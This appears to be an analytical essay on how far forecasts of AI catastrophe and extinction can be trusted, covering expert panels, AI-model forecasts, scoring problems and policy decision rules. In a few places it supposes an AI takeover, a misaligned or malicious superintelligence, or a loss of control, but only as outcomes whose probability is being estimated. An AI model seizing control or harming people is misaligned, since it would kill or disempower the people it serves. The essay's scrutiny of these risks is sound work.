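The Forecasting Research Institute describes the risk as roughly five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is more than 12 times as high. The gap presumably narrows because AI could still become very powerful after 2030 in the slow scenario.

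The right-hand column comes closest to measuring how dangerous experts think AGI would be if it arrived soon. They give a 90% chance that AI this capable would not kill a tenth of humanity this century. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%. Some forecasters thought AI would be so involved in wars, epidemics and everything else that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it.

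Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would raise the risk by leaving people less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity, because some expected a smaller disaster to prompt protective laws first. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, but this didn't count because the models had already been released.

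Working out the overall risk from the two scenarios would take a probability for each, but the 23% that earlier reports on LEAP gave for the rapid scenario isn't an ordinary probability. As a reader explains in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, FRI had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like that scenario. An expert who answers 23% might think there is a 23% chance that everyone on the panel will choose the rapid scenario, or might be sure that the world will be somewhere in between and expect 23% of the panel to see it as closer to the rapid one. FRI has since reworded its report to make this clear.

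Experts also expect faster AI progress to worsen ordinary hazards. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected this to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. With rapid progress, the experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. They consider a rise in cybercrime much more likely than a global catastrophe in either scenario. But they expect losses to be only about 50% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, a much smaller proportional increase than they expect in the risk of catastrophe.

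### What AI models forecast

FRI selects AIRO's models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. On 10 September 2026 the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their median forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe for 2050 was 6%, compared with 2% for the LEAP experts. The individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. For 2100, the models' median was more than twice the experts'.

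FRI also had each model forecast how well the best AI would score in six months, and estimate the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 if the score was at the 75th percentile of that forecast. This assumption raised the estimates by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Somewhat faster progress therefore mattered much less than the difference between LEAP's two scenarios.

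The models estimated a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe in the next 12 months. In the same month, Christiano put the chance of an irreversible loss of control within a year at 4%, which is 400 times as high. Part of the difference arises because the forecasts cover different events. His includes takeovers that people survive and takeovers in which the deaths come after the year ends. But if half of such takeovers killed most people soon afterwards, in line with his 2023 estimate, his figure for mass death would be about 2%, still 200 times the models' figure.

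In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), another team asked many more models the AI Impacts question, averaging five answers from each of 241 language models made by 33 developers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models were between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human experts' estimates vary much more widely.

The 241 models agree closely, but their answers are not independent, because developers train them on much of the same writing, including news stories about surveys of AI researchers and essays about p(doom). A model that had only learned what people usually say about the risk might also answer 5% or 10%. AIRO's models are fewer and more capable, and FRI publishes their record on other questions, but they too may share sources and mistakes.

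### Numbers from individual researchers

In autumn 2026, the estimates that drew most attention came from individuals at AI companies. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

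People can easily drop the conditions when they repeat these numbers. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly, but the summary at the top gives the deadline as "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten. Williams's 70% is also conditional, so it is not his overall estimate of the risk. If he thought there was a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would reduce the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

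Irving's estimate comes from a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, Palisade had released 12 of its 22 interviews with current and former staff of the largest AI companies. Palisade acknowledges that the group isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, those who agreed to take part mostly had something to say, and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

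The same is true of everyone who posted a number after Coxon's resignation. A researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to announce it, and reporters have little reason to quote one who does, so the average of these statements doesn't represent the opinion of AI company staff. The statements do show that several people who know the technology well consider extinction a serious possibility and say so, though their employers would probably prefer less alarming publicity.

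### Comparing ordinary harm with extreme harm

According to LEAP's median expert, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage is 31 times as likely by 2050 as a global catastrophe caused by AI. We can compare how much harm each might do by multiplying its probability by the smallest death toll that would qualify, which gives a minimum for its expected deaths (the average over all possible outcomes).

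| Event by 2050 | Probability | Smallest death toll | Minimum expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven harm event | 62% | 50 | 31 |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 800 million | 16 million |
| The same, with slow progress | 1% | 800 million | 8 million |
| The same, with rapid progress | 5% | 800 million | 40 million |

The much rarer event has a minimum about 500,000 times as high. The first row would be larger only if a person put the chance of a global catastrophe below about one in 26 million. Even if an AI accident killed 50 people every day until 2050, the total would be less than half a million.

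Strictly speaking, the minimum in the first row is zero deaths, because an event that did $100 billion of damage would qualify even if nobody died. AIRO's exchange rate treats that much damage as equivalent to 45,000 deaths. If every harm event counted as 45,000 deaths, the first row would come to about 28,000 deaths, still less than 1/500 of 16 million.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation compares the smallest possible version of each event. LEAP's question about harm events doesn't distinguish a train crash from an engineered epidemic that kills 100 million people, because neither reaches the threshold for a global catastrophe. If such an epidemic had a 5% chance of happening, it would add 5 million expected deaths to the first row. Any global catastrophe caused by AI would also count as a harm event, so about 60 of the 62 percentage points are left for smaller disasters. Those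 would have to kill almost 27 million people on average to match the 16 million expected deaths in the second row. That is far more than what most people would call an ordinary accident, but a severe pandemic could kill that many.

The figure of 800 million may also be too high. LEAP's definition covers people alive at the start of a five-year period who die by the end of it. About 60 million people die every year anyway, or 300 million in five years. If forecasters counted those deaths, AI would have to add only about 500 million, and the minimum would fall from 16 million to 10 million. However, medians may understate the expected deaths. In the AI Impacts survey, a minority with high estimates raised the mean well above the median, and the same could be true of LEAP.

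The calculation counts only deaths, so it gives no weight to a dictatorship that kills few people, to permanent disempowerment, or to the generations who would never be born after an extinction. It also leaves out the good that AI might do. In the tenth round of LEAP, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. Rapid progress would save 1.15 million lives that year, but according to the table above it would also add at least 32 million expected deaths from a global catastrophe by 2050. Saving 1.15 million lives a year would offset those deaths in about 28 years, and AI might save many more people from other diseases.

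Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on such probabilities applies here, because the death toll in the second row is so large that the result depends almost entirely on whether the true probability is 2%, 0.02% or practically zero. There is more evidence for the probability in the first row, because AI systems have already caused damage and people have long experience of industrial accidents and cyberattacks. But that row's minimum is so low that even a much better estimate of the probability would hardly change the comparison.

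### What the questions leave out about malice

None of the questions in these studies were about how likely AI is to want to harm people for its own sake. They were about what AI causes, so an accident, a terrorist attack and a takeover by a hateful machine could all count as the same outcome. When LEAP's forecasters explained their answers about harm events, they most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

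The categories in the Delphi study don't isolate malice either. Its "dangerous capabilities" could do harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or simple failure. Misalignment has its own category, but a misaligned AI could be malicious or indifferent. AIRO also tracks misalignment incidents without distinguishing between the two.

Two forecasters could therefore both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, one because they expect a cruel superintelligence and the other because they expect a careless company. Comparing the two dangers directly would require the chance of a catastrophe if someone builds AGI that isn't malicious, and the chance if someone builds a malicious superintelligence. It would also require the probability that each will exist. LEAP's rapid scenario gives a rough estimate of the first of these probabilities, since its experts probably expected little malice,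 but none of these studies includes the others.

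## How much weight the probabilities can bear

A government that restricted AI because of a 10% risk of catastrophe would have to explain where the 10% came from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can. They reissued the essay in autumn 2026, when p(doom) had become a common topic in politics and the news, because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

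Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises FRI's LEAP panel, and both men think forecasts of AI's progress or its economic effects can be useful. But they think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A ban on open AI models, for example, would take the models away from everyone who uses them, and a probability without evidence gives those people no reason to accept the loss. We would likewise ask for evidence if Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years.

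### Past cases, models and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor identify three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: from past cases, from a model, or from a forecaster's judgement.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers, or reference class, might change the estimate by 20%. Comparable cases are harder to find for political events. When people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, Tetlock suggested comparing an exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much less like anything that has happened before. They argue that we can't learn from the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasters who do use reference classes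 for AI can get starting rates that differ by a factor of thousands, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

A model can make up for a lack of past cases if people understand the process well. Nobody has seen an asteroid large enough to end civilisation hit the Earth, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. There is no comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. Some researchers estimate the computing power that AGI would need from the number of computations in a human brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the AGI. Carlsmith's argument is laid out like a model, with six premises, but the probability he gives each one is a judgement.

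Estimates of the risk differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The participants had spent months on the questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that their written reasons were mostly speculation anyone might offer. One was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe people out.

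Such a wide spread means many of these people must be badly wrong, but it doesn't show whether they are too worried or not worried enough.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Tetlock's remedy for vague expert forecasts was to define the event, set a deadline and wait to see whether it happened. In September 2026 the economist Tim Harford pointed out in the *Financial Times* that this doesn't work well when the event is everyone's death. Nobody would be left to check a forecast that came true, and if people survive past the deadline, someone who said 10% can reply that they gave survival a 90% chance.

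Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good record on other questions doesn't tell us whether to trust a forecaster's estimates of rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster will overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. To be 95% sure that the other forecaster would get the better score, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which averages the squared errors.

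Their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, luck would affect them more equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If every event had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So it is possible to detect overestimates of small risks, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim, but the 2022 tournament had only 172 questions, and few people will ever answer a thousand about rare events. Even then, skill at forecasting floods or coups might not carry over to forecasting AI risks.

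The logarithmic rule also gives forecasters an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that then happens, but almost no penalty for assigning 1% to an event that never happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this leads unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range, though they specify in a footnote that the rule rewards people for reporting their mean. A person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million should report about 1%. That isn't necessarily an exaggeration, since calculating expected harm also requires the mean. But a reader who sees only the 1% won't know that the person finds a negligible risk as plausible as a 2% risk.

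The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to avoid waiting for outcomes by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. This has worked as well as ordinary scoring for some questions, such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor object that once FRI has published a median, the easiest way to predict other people's forecasts is to stay close to it. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted others' views also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Their skill at predicting other forecasters doesn't mean they understood AI.

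### Wishes and power

Carissa Véliz, a University of Oxford philosopher who wrote *Prophecy* (2026), doubts that people make these predictions only to find out what will happen. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and that what people want influences what they expect. She suspects that some people warn of extinction partly as a marketing strategy. She also fears that people frightened by such warnings may hand power to those who promise to keep them safe. The executives who decide how fast to build AI may feel protected by their fortunes and bunkers, while other people carry most of the risk.

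Harford retells a story from her book about Louis XI of France, whose astrologer correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. The king planned to have the astrologer executed, but first asked him when he himself would die. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and so saved his own life.

Véliz's objection is a good reason to ask who gains from a forecast, but we can't judge from motives whether it is too high. A company may exaggerate the danger to look powerful or play it down to avoid regulation. Véliz thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth, although she also says nobody has a clue.

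Numbers can also lose their meaning when they reach the people who use them. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts had turned a vague fear into a number, which an official then turned back into a vague feeling. Harford adds that even an accurate number may not help. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power without thinking seriously about whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops.

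### Why others use the numbers anyway

Molly Hickman of Metaculus, who used to work at FRI, replied to the essay in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that everyone who takes a position on AI has a rough probability in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number when they write that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimism, which would be about 0.015%, or one in 6,700.

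Hickman also thinks numbers make disagreements clearer. She imagines one person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, already ten times the person's overall estimate. The error supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have found it if the person had only called the risk negligible.

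Her real example is the Metaculus question of whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good argument for using probabilities when the press disagrees, but the forecasters had a deadline within about a year and new evidence every week.

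A wide range of estimates can still support a choice of policy. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, asked in his newsletter what a non-expert should do when AI researchers' estimates have quartiles of 1% and 25%. One of his readers answered that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance justify much the same policy, because both are far too high. This argument depends on accepting that the risk is at least 1% or 2%, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates.

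Another reader of Hanania's newsletter noticed that some low forecasts probably assume that governments will regulate AI, so those forecasts can't show that regulation is unnecessary. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point about asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for the Earth, the risk of extinction from one would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection programme. It is harder to ask what would happen if people did nothing about AI than about asteroids, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that works.

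Forecasters can also study smaller or nearer events, which people can observe. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. Even this forecast would take a long time to check. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so a decade without one would do little to show which rate was right.

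It is also unclear how much small disasters reveal about large ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal writes that too few people have died because of AI to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe today's AI, not the systems people fear. Extrapolation works for asteroids because the same physics applies to small and large ones. It might work fairly well for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, where a bigger disaster could resemble a smaller one. An AI takeover would depend on abilities that no system has had yet, so past accidents are much less useful for estimating its likelihood.

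### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with what the participants had predicted. Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

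| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these four results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The results aren't independent tests, because the rapid improvement of language models explains most of them.

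The experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters because they expected technology of all kinds to advance faster, not because they understood AI better. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. A general expectation of faster progress would explain both results, but this is only a guess because different specialists answered the AI and climate questions.

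Across all the tournament's resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. This result doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 advice that anyone using these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', which they based on research that had found superforecasters more accurate than domain experts. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend formula.

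FRI had hoped to use participants' short-range accuracy to judge whose estimates of long-range risk to trust, but it found almost no correlation between the two. The most accurate quarter of participants weren't reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. The results therefore don't vindicate either the people who feared AI or those who dismissed the danger.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI's progress are a reason to raise their estimates of the danger, but perhaps not by much. LEAP's experts put the risk by 2050 only a few percentage points higher if progress was rapid. The sceptics in FRI's study of cruxes already expected very capable AI this century, but didn't expect disaster to follow.

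More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The results will show how accurate the forecasters were over about eight years, which matters because there is little evidence on longer forecasts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser as finding no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones.

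### Can AI models forecast any better?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill, takes some questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the second kind of question. FRI gives this progress as a reason to take the forecasts on its AIRO website seriously.

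FRI's statistical test could not rule out that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, but it didn't show that they were. FRI also had to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on later questions, because they had made their forecasts in 2024. It planned to ask superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast*. It says that in 2024 the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although they normally forecast and update as a team. It also thinks many of the questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, are too easy to answer from records. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters made the related complaint that AI does well where data are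 plentiful but struggles with political judgement where they are sparse.

An AI might also copy the market. Good Judgment points to FRI's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, analysed 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that, after correcting for the number of comparisons, none clearly beat the price shown to them. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, so this result doesn't favour people over machines. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that claims of parity with superforecasters haven't yet been tested rigorously enough to rule out luck or leaked answers.

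Even if the systems are as good as superforecasters on these questions, they may not be as good at estimating the chance of an AI takeover in the 2040s. Most of the questions are answered within weeks or months, and the systems can learn from many similar ones with known answers. There are no known answers to learn from for a takeover in the 2040s, and no useful market price to copy, because a person who bet on human extinction couldn't collect. A system, like a person, could also score very well on ordinary questions while overstating tiny risks a thousandfold.

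An AI model can answer thousands of questions about rare events, which would tire human forecasters, so FRI could test whether events the model gives a 0.1% chance happen about once in a thousand times. If they did, that would be much better evidence than today's rankings for trusting its small probabilities, but it would not prove that its estimates of the risk from AI were sound.

### Who answers, and how researchers ask

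About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament, and 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about existential risk. One reader commenting on FRI's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that specialists willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, which may also make them more worried about AI.

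Narayanan and Kapoor think selection inflates estimates among AI researchers, who tend to join the field because they believe AI will change the world, and among safety researchers, for whom a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. They extend the argument to forecasters, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. Judging by the 9%, this probably explains less about the tournament's superforecasters. Selection might even make superforecasters underestimate the risk. They earned the title by answering short-range questions, and the formula that assumed nothing would change did well on questions like these, so people who tend to expect little change may be more likely to become superforecasters.

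Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they don't examine those reasons. They say the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This principle is about what governments may do, and a person could accept it and still think the true risk is higher than most forecasts.

The effect of wording can be far larger than the differences between groups. FRI asked 912 college graduates for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. When it asked people from the same sample to answer as "1 in X", with examples of very unlikely events such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Neither wording is neutral, because a percentage encourages people to choose a whole number from 1 to 99, and examples like lightning may pull them towards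 tiny numbers.

An FRI employee commenting on the result thought the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect could still be large. If the wording shifted superforecasters' answers by only a thousandth as much as the public's, their estimates would still change by a factor of 750.

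Wording also affects AI researchers' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey that gave some researchers a year and asked for the probability that AI would reach a milestone by then, and gave others a probability and asked for the year. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both questions, but the two groups' answers didn't match, and the organisers averaged them.

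### What follows from 0.4%, 2% or 10%

These three numbers are close to the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, LEAP's estimate of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, and the AI Impacts median for extinction or severe disempowerment at any time. Those estimates are for different events, but to compare decision rules, suppose that each number is someone's estimate of the chance that AI kills 800 million people by 2050.

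A government that goes by *expected value* compares a policy's cost with the average harm it would prevent. The third column below shows how much a policy that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth, valuing each death at $2.2 million as AIRO does. The last column spreads the risk evenly over 24 years.

| Estimate | Expected deaths | Value of cutting the risk by a tenth | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
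| 0.4% | 3.2 million | $0.7 trillion | 1 in 6,000 |
| 2% | 16 million | $3.5 trillion | 1 in 1,200 |
| 10% | 80 million | $18 trillion | 1 in 230 |

A policy that cost $2 trillion, including the value of any AI benefits it delayed, would be worthwhile if the risk were 2% or 10%, but not if it were 0.4%. A policy that cost $100 billion would be worthwhile at all three, so people with these estimates could agree on it without settling who was right. But at 0.015%, the highest risk that Narayanan and Kapoor would apparently call optimistic, the cheaper policy would be worth about $26 billion, which is less than it cost.

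The calculation also assumes that the policy works. If the policy is as likely to raise the risk by a tenth as to lower it by a tenth, its expected benefit is zero whether the risk is 0.4% or 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably make things worse, so they could agree with their opponents on p(doom) and still disagree about what to do.

Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever be born. On that view, the loss is so large that all three estimates lead to the same decision, as would a probability of one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God even if he is very unlikely to exist, because the possible loss from not believing is infinite.

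A government that uses a *tolerable-risk threshold* doesn't have to put a price on the future, but it does have to decide in advance how much risk to accept, as regulators of some dangerous industries do. All three estimates would exceed a limit of one in 10,000 a year, but only the 10% estimate would exceed one in 1,000. The government therefore needs a precise probability only if the estimates fall on both sides of its limit.

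The effect of unreliable estimates also depends on who has the burden of proof. They count against developers who must show that their systems are below the limit, because the developers can't show it. They protect developers if the government must instead show that a system is above the limit before it can intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about freedom supports putting the burden on the government, while people who fear extinction usually prefer something closer to putting it on developers.

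Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good whatever the estimate, even if the risk is negligible. Preparing for pandemics is an obvious candidate, since epidemics can start without AI. One reader of their essay replied that a policy should also be good enough if the risk turns out to be high. If the risk were 10%, better hospitals and vaccines would still help against an engineered virus, but they would do much less to stop an AI takeover.
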